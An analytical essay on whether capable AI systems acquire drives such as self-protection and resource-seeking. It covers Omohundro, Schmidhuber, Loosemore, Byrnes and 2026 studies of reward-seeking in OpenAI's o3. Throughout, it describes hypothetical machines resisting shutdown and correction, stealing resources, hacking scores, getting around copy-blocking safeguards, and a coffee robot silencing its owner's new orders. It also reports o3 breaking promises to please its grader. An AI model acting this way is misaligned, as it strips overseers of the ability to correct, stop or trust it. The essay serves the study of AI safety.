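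According to a theorem that began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, an agent with no weaknesses of this kind acts as if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, multiply the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and add up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

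Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. He chose it because chess sounds harmless. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which he gave in Memphis in March 2008, he predicted that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

### Deriving self-protection and the pursuit of resources

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it. It could try to stop the owner, with a 50% chance of success, at a cost equivalent to 20 games. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. Resisting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480, so the robot resists. More generally, let *p* be the chance that resistance works and *c* its cost, and let the two *V*s be the utility the robot expects if it is on or off. It resists whenever

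$$p\,(V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}})>c$$

The robot avoids being turned off only because it can't win chess games while it is off, so it doesn't need to fear death. Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot believes its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, and its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

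The pursuit of resources follows in the same way. Let *V*(*R*) be the number of games the robot expects to win with resources *R*. It will take a further amount *r* whenever

$$V(R+r)-V(R)>c$$

Omohundro imagined a robot built to win chess games. It would steal computers if they raised its expected wins from 1,000 to 1,100 and the risk of getting caught offset only 30 of those extra wins. It would also rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he said in San Francisco. Over a long enough period, the robot would look beyond the Earth, where most resources are.

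The robot would also resist anyone who tried to add checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. A machine that was losing a war might accept new goals that kept part of the old ones, to avoid being destroyed. A machine might also give itself a desire for revenge and let its enemies know, to deter them from attacking.

### What the derivation assumes

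The theorem requires a machine's preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify what they are. A machine that valued obeying its owner's latest instruction above everything else would also avoid driving in circles, but it would switch off when told. Omohundro's argument for self-protection requires that the machine have a goal about the future and expect to achieve it better by staying on. If the robot cared about chess victories by any robot, and an equally good replacement was ready, its two *V*s would be nearly equal and it would have almost no reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro answers that a machine will usually trust its own commitment to its goal more than anyone else's.

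The machine also has to know about the plug and be able to do something about it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to attack its owner. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which can consider only legal moves. But Omohundro's robot plans actions in the physical world, which includes its owner and its plug. The objection therefore shows that only a machine with a broad model of its surroundings would have the drives, and an AGI would have such a model.

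Omohundro also has to assume that nothing in the machine's goals outweighs the drives. He acknowledges this, describing the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". If the robot counted hurting a person as a loss of 10,000 games, it would not fight its owner for the sake of 1,000 games. Its designers would have to get that number right and think of every kind of harm that mattered.

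He was less hopeful about forbidding dangerous behaviour. In Memphis he considered a machine whose designers had given it a kind of revulsion at altering its own code. If it wanted the result badly enough, it would look for a way around the rule. It might build a second machine to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that.

The weakest step in Omohundro's argument is his claim that almost every powerful AI will become this kind of agent. As he noted, a machine has a reason to fix an inconsistency only if the inconsistency wastes more resources than fixing it would take. Some inconsistencies may waste so little that no machine would fix them. The derivation works well as a warning about what to avoid when designing an agent with long-term goals, but we can't use it to estimate how many future machines will be like that.

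Omohundro thought disaster was avoidable. He wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals and society to constrain them with laws and enforcement, as it does human sociopaths. He also took up the idea of proving that systems are safe, which Goertzel had strongly doubted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, he wrote a paper on provably safe systems with the institute's president, Max Tegmark.

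People still use his reasoning. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

### Schmidhuber's reward for learning

Omohundro asked what other drives a machine with a goal would have. Schmidhuber, who co-founded NNAISENSE, has spent decades designing machines with a drive to learn. Hawkins compares intelligence to a map, but a machine that explores also has to decide where to look next, and Schmidhuber proposed a reward to guide that choice.

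He starts from the link between understanding and compression. Anyone who finds a pattern in a set of observations can describe them more briefly. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, fits into a short piece of code that saves a great deal of space in recording how apples fall. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the machine a compressor, a program that stores its whole history of actions and observations in as few bits as it can. A separate program, the controller, chooses what to do, and it earns a reward whenever the compressor improves:

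$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1)=C\big(p(t),\,h(\le t+1)\big)-C\big(p(t+1),\,h(\le t+1)\big)$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the compressor at time *t*, *h*(≤ *t*+1) is the history up to time *t*+1, and *C* is the number of bits the compressor needs to store that history. Suppose the history took 1,000 bits. The machine then learns that a light always flashes before a certain door opens, so it no longer has to record every opening separately. The history now takes 940 bits, so the reward is 60. If the compressor learns nothing more, the next reward is 0.

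The old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history, because the history keeps growing. Suppose the old compressor needed 950 bits for yesterday's history and would need 1,000 for today's longer one, while the new compressor needs 940 for today's. The reward should be 60, the number of bits saved on today's history. Comparing yesterday's 950 with today's 940 would give a reward of only 10 and leave out most of what the machine had learned.

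The formula rewards progress in prediction, so the machine gets bored in a dark room, where it can soon predict everything it sees, and in front of a screen of random static, where it can never predict anything. It earns the most reward from things it doesn't yet understand but can learn to. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of what babies, scientists, artists and comedians do.

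He often says that such machines set their own goals, but in the formula the designer fixes the reward and the machine chooses only the experiments that will earn it. The machine still has a lot of freedom, because a designer who knows that it is curious can't predict what it will be curious about.

The controller tries to maximise the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. Schmidhuber notes that this takes into account the machine's expected lifespan, and therefore "the possibility to extend it through appropriate actions". This is the same as Omohundro's argument for self-protection, except that the machine would lose future discoveries instead of future chess games. A machine that expects to save 60 bits a day for another 100 days would lose 6,000 bits if it were switched off.

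Designers can also include an ordinary external reward, for example by taking points away when a robot bumps into a wall. The simplest method is to add it to the curiosity reward. They could penalise harm to people in the same way, but the penalty would have to outweigh the reward for curiosity. If an experiment earned the machine 60 points for curiosity and lost it 10 for hurting someone, the machine would still gain 50. In his paper, Schmidhuber expressly sets aside the possibility that curiosity will "kill the cat", and he doesn't discuss what it might do to anyone else.

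### Would curious machines leave people alone?

Schmidhuber expects the most capable machines to be curious. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), he told an audience that AIs free to set their own goals would become smarter than those that were not. He expects the free ones to go into space, where nearly all the matter and energy is, and build more and bigger AIs. They would spread through the solar system, then the galaxy, and people would be unable to follow. When asked whether people could lose control of AI, he said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry.

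One of his reasons is that creatures are mostly interested in others like themselves. He told the consulting firm BCG in 2017 that politicians care about other politicians and frogs about other frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will likewise care mainly about one another. People are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them all, and he said the world's ants still weighed about as much as its people.

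He made a similar argument to Elon Musk, with whom he said he had talked for hours. Teslarati quotes him as saying that people should worry about beings that are similar to them and share their goals, because those are the ones they may end up fighting.

But creatures with different goals can still fight if they need the same thing, as farmers and locusts do over a crop. Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal will need matter and energy, which people also need. He too predicted that machines would go into space, but he did not find this comforting.

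Goertzel's comparison with ants already had the problem that people destroy nests to build on them. Schmidhuber is talking about ants as a whole, which have survived. They are tiny, numerous and able to live almost anywhere. Great apes need large areas of forest and are endangered, even though many people find them fascinating. Humans need farmland, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, so in this respect we are more like the apes.

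The promise of space also depends on what happens before the machines leave Earth. In September 2026 Schmidhuber wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) that self-improving software had become practical, but that full self-improvement would also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. The machines would presumably have to build that hardware on Earth, with mines, factories, power stations and launch sites, before they could move anywhere else, and during that time the nearest resources would be ours.

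Even after the machines left Earth, they might still want the sun's energy, since the sun is by far the largest source in the solar system. If they surrounded it with enough collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if they had no hostility toward people.

Schmidhuber could answer that machines with the rest of the solar system would give up very little by sparing the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. This is a good reply if the machines care about people even slightly, but completely indifferent machines would have no reason to give up even that much.

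He does sometimes suggest that they will care. In the 2024 talk he predicted that AI scientists would be "super interested" in the civilisation they came from, and according to a podcast description on VoiceRank, he expects this interest to make them want to protect life. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that they will lose interest in humans, since on his own theory interest lasts only while there is something left to learn. Even AIs that stayed curious about us might be content with records of us, or might want to experiment on us.

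Schmidhuber is optimistic about the near future because companies have to sell products that customers think are good for them. He estimated that, as a result, 95% of AI research aims to make people's lives easier. He accepted that the other 5% improves weapons and that nobody can stop the arms race, but he worries more about hydrogen bombs. Customers' power to refuse a bad product would give them no influence over the self-directed machines that he expects to come later.

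### Loosemore's case against the maverick nanny

Loosemore, the founder of Susaro, attacked Omohundro's argument directly. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), which he published from Wells College in Aurora, New York, he set out to show that a whole family of disaster stories makes no sense. He did not doubt that machines could become extremely powerful, and had written an essay with Goertzel called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

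The nanny is a machine whose makers tell it to maximise human pleasure, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In Luke Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore pointed out that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the machine in the story is supposed to be superintelligent.

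He developed this into an argument about consistency. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts have fuzzy edges, its knowledge goes out of date, its probability estimates may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short when time runs out. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of exactly this kind of failure, it must answer "I don't care" and carry on for the story to work. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argued that no coherent mind could accept it while knowing how fallible its own reasoning was.

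He blamed the mistake on a picture of AI he called Canonical Logical AI, in which the machine stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and chooses its actions by a single calculation of expected utility. In such a machine, one badly written goal can ruin everything. He thought Omohundro's sociopathic robot also depended on this picture.

Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. People seem to read this way. A letter written halfway between an A and an H looks like an H in "THE" and an A in "CAT", because the neighbouring letters influence how we see it.

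Loosemore expected a machine's motives to work this way too. A request to make people happy would be only one influence on what it did. The machine would also consider that people object to being drugged by force, that doctors ask for consent, and that its programmers looked horrified when it described the plan. The drip fits the request but conflicts with nearly all the other considerations, so the machine would look for something else.

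He added that nobody had ever built a logical general intelligence, while the world's roughly seven billion people were all general intelligences of the swarm kind. If someone did build a logical one, he expected it to notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm.

### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against a view like Loosemore's. He imagined an AI that learns what happiness looks like from pictures of smiling people and, once it is far more powerful, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was picturing a sort of ghost inside the machine that would read the machine's code and correct the programmers' mistakes.

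Yudkowsky thought the AI might be able to tell the two kinds of face apart, but both would count toward its goal. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, summed up this reply as "The genie knows, but doesn't care," a phrase that became well known.

This answers Loosemore's charge of contradiction. The nanny's "I don't care" would be terrible news, but it is logically consistent. Omohundro's theory separates beliefs from utilities, so a machine can correct every false belief and still have the same utilities. It can know that it makes mistakes about how to reach its goal, and even that its programmers wrote down the wrong goal, without having any reason to adopt the one they meant.

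For the same reason, a logical machine would probably not turn itself into Loosemore's kind of swarm. It might adopt his way of reasoning if that worked better, but it would have no reason to give up its goal.

Loosemore had a stronger argument when he asked why anyone would build the machine that way, since its designers could add code that compares each plan with what they intended. Yudkowsky agreed this was a good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they always approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

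The two men were imagining different designs. If approval is something the machine tries to maximise, it has a reason to manufacture it. If asking first is a condition that every plan must meet, including a plan to rewire the programmers, Loosemore is right that the machine has to ask. It could still be dangerous, because it might find actions the condition doesn't cover, as Omohundro's machine did when it built a helper to do what it could not do itself. It might also be very good at persuading people to say yes.

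When *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected more generally that designers can probably guard against any particular disaster once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many possible disasters for anyone to think of them all. The reader acknowledged that Loosemore's claim went further, since he expected his kind of machine to be careful and benevolent in general.

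Large numbers of weak constraints would help with disasters that nobody had foreseen, because if one constraint is wrong, hundreds of others can outweigh it. But this works only if they don't all go wrong together, and a machine that learned every constraint from the same examples could have the same gap in all of them. Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine learned its goal with a neural network, which Loosemore considered closer to his own approach than to the logical one. It failed because its training pictures included no microscopic faces.

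Loosemore's seven billion examples are also less reassuring than he suggests. People rarely misunderstand a request as badly as the nanny does, which is evidence for his view. But nearly everyone resists being killed, most people would like more money, and some have become murderous dictators. Hawkins would attribute this behaviour to the old brain, and he may be right. If so, people's good behaviour may also come partly from instincts that a machine would lack, such as affection for children or distress at someone else's pain.

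In the online discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the essay version of the paper, Loosemore said that critics had misunderstood how a swarm system would correct itself, and admitted that he had not explained it in enough detail. The missing detail matters because the process that lets a thousand constraints override one bad goal could also let them override a good one.

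## Do capable machines acquire goals that nobody gave them?

Hawkins compares intelligence to a map, which has no wishes, and concludes that a machine will have only the goals its designers build into it. Steven Byrnes, who credits Hawkins with first interesting him in neuroscience as a path to AGI, accepts most of Hawkins's account of the brain but rejects this conclusion. In a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes agreed that a fairly simple learning procedure produces human intelligence and that the procedure has no goals, but he thought a machine built around it could still kill everyone by accident. He thinks brain-like AGI needs something comparable to the control rods that Enrico Fermi invented before building the first nuclear reactor, and nobody has yet come up with such an invention.

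### The planner and the Judge

Byrnes starts from Hawkins's own story about the tigers, in which the neocortex describes two routes to food and the old brain rejects one. He turns this into a two-part design. A learning system builds a model of the world and uses it to propose plans, and a part he calls the Judge scores each plan. The machine carries out plans that score well and looks for alternatives to those that score badly.

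Hawkins accepts that his construction robots on Mars would need something that does the Judge's job, but he doesn't explain in his book how to build it.

But the Judge probably can't be very clever. If it understood the world as well as the learning system does, it would be an intelligent machine too, and designers would have to give it goals as well. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. Such a program has no concept of a Mars settlement, and it receives only unlabeled patterns of activity from the learning system.

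The Judge also has to score the intermediate steps. Suppose the settlement needs a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that has run out. The robot has to come up with substitutes, and the Judge has to give the promising ones high scores even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes suggests that value spreads backwards from the goal to the steps, as he thinks it does in the brain. Once the pattern for the settlement has a high score, a plan in which the oxygen machine leads to the settlement gives the oxygen machine a high score too. The gear and the lubricant then get high scores in the same way.

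A machine like this would soon value many things that no programmer had listed. Most would be harmless, like lubricant, and the machine could not do its work without them. So Hawkins's rule that a machine has only the goals its designers install can't be true of intermediate goals, at least in this design, though it could still be true of top-level goals.

One reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a large neural network that had learned to recognise good plans but had no goals of its own. Byrnes was open to this, but he didn't know how anyone would train it. He wondered about showing it 5,000 examples of machines that accept correction and 5,000 of machines that don't. The network might learn the right distinction, or some other difference between the two sets that happened to fit every example.

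### How the scores can go wrong

The Judge's rule may leave out something people care about. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs an American company, whose shareholders threaten to sue unless the Judge scores only the share price, with higher as good and lower as bad. For a year or two the machine makes excellent business decisions. Meanwhile it learns how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price to infinity. It also makes preparations, which involve a pandemic, to stop anyone from restoring the computers.

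Byrnes argues that any rule simple enough for the Judge will be a crude approximation of what its designers want, and a machine that pursues the approximation may do something very different from what they had in mind. He expects people to reply that share price was an obviously foolish goal, and he asks what they would write instead. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of his series, he adds that designers can't ask for solutions they would not have thought of and also forbid loopholes, because a loophole is one such solution.

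Even with a perfect rule, the stored scores could drift from it. The oxygen machine has a high score because it once seemed to lead to the settlement. If the settlers later find a better source of oxygen, the robot may keep building oxygen machines until the Judge corrects the score, and the robot might come to resist the correction.

Byrnes's example of such a drift is Hawkins himself. Evolution gave Hawkins an old brain that rewards survival and reproduction, yet he cares more about knowledge than about genes. Part of his book explains how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could happily plan to defeat his own motivation system without seeing how a machine might defeat the motivation system people gave it.

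The example is awkward for Hawkins because he can't blame it on a careless designer. It shows that a learning system can turn against the drives that trained it, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. Hawkins's own rebellion has led him to a harmless proposal, an archive in orbit around the sun. He could also reply that the old brain contains many conflicting drives, so a machine with a single consistent Judge would have less to rebel against.

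Hawkins also relies on safety features, like the system in his car that brakes before a collision. Byrnes considers a comparable feature that would stop a machine from copying itself, perhaps by detecting and blocking attempts to copy its source code. A machine with the goal of copying itself would treat this program as another obstacle, and would be far more intelligent than the program. It might write new software that did the same work without copying any of the original code.

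Byrnes would install the safeguard anyway. It would help while the machine was still inexperienced and might copy itself by accident. Later it would be reliable only if the machine wanted to keep it, in which case the machine might even repair it. Whether the machine wants to keep it depends on the Judge, so the safeguard is most likely to fail in machines whose goals have already gone wrong. The alternative is a barrier that even a very intelligent machine can't break. Byrnes mentions a proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that involves nested airtight boxes, Faraday cages to block radio signals, and laser interlocks. This might work for a machine that only answers questions, but not for one that has to leave the box to build something on Mars.

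### The robot that avoids an order

Byrnes uses the Judge to explain Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which Hawkins had found hard to believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Judge gives 10 points for delivering coffee. The robot's owner is walking towards it, and the robot predicts with 90% confidence that she will ask for tea instead. If it hears her, its rule will change and it will fetch tea.

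The robot compares three plans. It can keep listening, switch off its microphone, or run the coffee grinder while she speaks. Switching off the microphone loses 1 point because it takes time. Running the grinder loses no points, because the robot needs ground coffee anyway, and has an 80% chance of drowning her out. The table shows each plan's expected score under the coffee rule and under another rule that gives 10 points for bringing whatever the owner wants. All the scores are invented.

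| Plan | Rule rewards bringing coffee | Rule rewards bringing what the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | 1 | 10 |
| Switch off the microphone | 9 | 0 |
| Run the grinder while she speaks | 8.2 | 2.8 |

Under the coffee rule, listening scores only 1, because there is a 10% chance that the robot will still be fetching coffee afterwards. The robot still scores its plans by this old rule, so it switches off the microphone. With these numbers, it would do so whenever it estimated the chance of a new order at more than 50%. If its estimate were below 50% but above zero, it would run the grinder instead.

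This robot's makers gave it a task and the ability to plan, and it worked out that a conversation could interfere with the task. Nobody designed it to ignore later requests, though Hawkins thought a robot would do so only if somebody had.

They could try to fix it by taking off another 9 points for switching off the microphone. That plan would then score 0, so listening would be better, but the grinder would still score 8.2. The second rule works much better because it gives the robot good reason to listen. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for something like it, but he worries that a simple Judge can't detect what the owner wants. It would have to rely on a sign, such as the owner saying thank you, and the robot might find other ways to produce that sign. He also thinks that installing a goal may be gradual and error-prone, so even careful people might end up with a rule closer to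 the first column than they intended.

The example works only if the robot treats the conversation as an event it can plan around. A robot that planned only its route to the kitchen would keep listening. Byrnes makes this condition explicit in the revised series, where he writes that instrumental convergence is not inevitable and that it comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, when efforts to gain power or safety have had time to produce benefits.

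Byrnes doesn't think designers can solve the problem by leaving out preferences about the future. In his view, a machine without them would achieve little, and a less cautious company would soon build one that had them. But people combine preferences about the future with others, such as a wish to keep their word, and human societies still developed science and a world economy. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture, although nobody yet knows how to give it one. His claim is more moderate than Omohundro's, and it is harder for Hawkins to dismiss because it doesn't predict that every machine with a goal will fight its owner.

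### Could a machine do without the Judge?

Designers could avoid these problems if a machine with no Judge were still useful. A 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* recommends such a machine and tries to argue fully for a claim that Hawkins had only asserted. The argument's premises are that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs emotions to create goals. If both are true, an artificial neocortex on its own has no goals.

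The first premise has good experimental support. Researchers who stimulate regions deep in the brain can reliably produce seven basic emotions, including fear, rage, care and play, and all mammals seem to have them.

The paper acknowledges that its support for the second is indirect. It relies partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain damage had left them with very little emotion. Their intellect was largely intact, but they made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. The paper also describes people in virtual reality, such as someone who begins to feel sick on a simulated roller coaster and so forms the goal of getting off. This is evidence that a feeling can create a goal, but not that only feelings can.

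Designers would give the proposed machine two permanent goals, learning about the world and answering questions, and would build them outside the artificial neocortex. A novelty detector would direct its attention to unfamiliar things. The machine would abandon a question after a set time and ask its users when unsure of their preferences. It would produce intermediate results while working on a problem, but the paper compares these to places visited on a map and argues that they would not become lasting goals, so the machine would never acquire the goal of staying switched on.

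This design does have a modest Judge, because something has to score novelty and decide when an answer is good enough. Schmidhuber's curious machine had a reason to prolong its life, because everything it might learn in the future counted toward its goal. The machine in the paper would lack that reason only if its curiosity took no account of later discoveries. The time limit helps in the same way, since a machine that gains nothing after ten minutes has little reason to survive another year. Much of the safety therefore comes from a short planning horizon and limited powers, and would remain even if the theory about emotions were wrong.

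A subgoal can also do harm without lasting. The coffee robot needs to avoid its owner for only a minute.

Byrnes had once been keen on a similar machine, which would learn purely by predicting what it would sense next. He explained in the discussion below his review that he had lost his enthusiasm partly because people want robots and not just answers, and partly because he had come to doubt that such a machine would be very capable.

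A system that learns by prediction keeps the ideas that turn out to be right and discards the others. But some ideas come true because the system acts on them. "I will move my arm" is correct whenever the arm then moves, and the same goes for "I will break this problem into parts" and "I will read the first line again". Accuracy therefore can't show which of those last two is the better way to think. A reward can, because one of them leads to solutions more often. Byrnes concluded that without rewards a machine might give whatever answer came to mind, but would struggle to learn when to divide up a problem or abandon an approach that isn't working.

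Damasio's patients fit Byrnes's view quite well. They knew a great deal and could reason, but they could not choose. In the *AI and Ethics* design, the users' preferences make up for the missing emotions. That could work for a choice between two bridges or two medical treatments, but not for the thousands of small choices about what to think about next, because nobody would have time to make them for the machine.

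One weakness of the argument is that language models learn a good deal about solving problems just by predicting text. The text contains many examples of people dividing up problems and giving up on dead ends, so a model can copy these habits without being rewarded for them. A machine that learned only from its own senses would have fewer such examples. Byrnes was not certain of the argument, and said he wouldn't want to strongly discourage others from working on the idea.

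Byrnes and Hawkins agree on the narrower point. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game it plays and uses it to plan. If its reward is always zero, he writes, it will produce random outputs forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice". The example also supports his doubts about capability, because that version of MuZero would never learn to win a game.

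A mathematical result from 2025 is also consistent with the map argument. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can observe their whole environment and always act the same way in the same situation. If such an agent does well enough at every goal in a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good model, or map, of how its environment changes. The theorem does not imply that anything with a good map must have goals.

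### What reinforcement learning does to language models

Nobody has built a machine with the full abilities of a neocortex, so nobody can test the Judge on one. But developers regularly attach a scoring rule to a capable language model. After the model has learned from text, it attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These models provide some evidence about whether a system learns what its scoring rule was meant to teach.

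Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. They rewarded only correct answers. Each run used 1,600 questions, with eight attempts at each, and the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They tested the trained models on 512 questions with wrong hints. The models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

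The reward never mentioned hints. But with four possible answers, a guess is right a quarter of the time and a hint that is right half the time does better, so a model that is poor at arithmetic gains by following it. Soubki and colleagues show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how such a trait spreads. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the change in its frequency *T* during one training step is

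$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here *s* is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *ω* is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Suppose that 20% of answers follow the hint. If a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.4 and of all the others by 0.9, the share that follow the hint rises by 8 points to 28%. The covariance of *s* and *ω* is 0.08, which equals that rise. The equation has no term for what the developers wanted. Any trait that tends to occur in high-scoring answers will spread, whether or not it is the reason for the score.

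Following hints is a habit, though, which a model can have without pursuing anything. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something closer to a goal. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model deliberately ignored the user.

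Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect. If the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model aiming to please the grader will behave the same as one aiming to follow the developers' intentions. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

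They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
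| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned from any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate shown in the table, so the documents about a grader that liked finished tasks did not make it less honest. The fall to 9% shows that the late version could keep its promises, and that whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward.

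Højmark and colleagues also used inconsequential style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. The method also worked on models that the team had trained to please one known party. In another experiment, they compared gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

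Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the paper, has since warned in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* against confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. He gives the well-known example of a program that was supposed to race a boat but went round in circles collecting points. It hacked its reward, but it had no concept of reward, so it can't have been seeking one. Hawkins could put the boat's behaviour down to poor engineering, since the rule for scoring points was badly written. But the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, which is much more like having a goal.

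It is debatable whether anyone gave o3 this goal. The developers rewarded it for high scores, but they wanted it to do the tasks and used the scores only to measure that. The test also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second would be more dangerous, because the model would have no reason to please the grader once the grader lost power over it.

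Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the claim that rewarding a capable model inevitably makes it care about rewards.

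Varied training may be part of the explanation. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If training covers 100 equally common tasks, only 1% of it reinforces a trick that helps with one task, but all of it can reinforce the habit of asking what the grader wants.

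The same process can spread good traits. OpenAI trained a model mostly on ordinary reinforcement learning data, with a small share that rewarded beneficial traits, and found that the model's behaviour improved well beyond the cases that share covered. So developers can influence which traits spread if they know what to reward. This gives some support to Hawkins's confidence in engineers, although he expected them to install goals directly and these engineers had to shape them indirectly through training.

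None of these experiments shows a model seeking power or trying to survive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training will push models toward such behavior, because rewarding outcomes strengthens reasoning about how to achieve them, and such reasoning tends to lead to subgoals like gathering resources. This applies Omohundro's argument to training and needs to be tested separately.

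To test whether models resist being stopped, researchers typically give a model a task, let it discover that someone is about to shut it down, and watch whether it interferes. The results are hard to interpret. A model that interferes may be protecting its task, as the coffee robot does, but it may also have misunderstood which instruction took priority, or be copying a role from fiction. If it complies, it may have done so because it recognised that it was being tested.

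### How much of this applies to a machine like the neocortex?

Byrnes warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people write, and that this is also why they usually follow instructions sensibly. A brain-like machine would get its abilities largely from rewards and planning, so he expects it to find many more loopholes. If he is right, bad behavior in language models is no better a guide to brain-like AGI than good behavior is.

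Some of that bad news may come from imitation. When a language model predicts what an ambitious or frightened person would write next, the prediction becomes the model's output, so it can act out goals that appear in its training text. A machine like the neocortex could predict that a person will run away from a tiger without running itself. In this respect, Hawkins's map argument is more convincing for the machine he wants to build than for the ones that exist.

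The o3 results are more relevant because they concern what happens after developers add a scoring rule, which a robot on Mars would also need. They support Byrnes's claim that a learner can come to value something other than what the rule was meant to teach. But the grader scores o3 only during training, while Byrnes's Judge would remain inside the machine and keep correcting its scores. That might reduce the drift, or it might give the machine a permanent reason to interfere with the Judge.

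An experiment on a neocortex-like machine could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could put two versions of the same learning system in a simulated house. One would have a simple Judge that rewards fetching a cup. The other would have no rewards and would move at random or wherever people sent it. Both could learn that a bell means a new order is coming and that closing a door keeps the sound out, but nobody would reward either version for closing the door.

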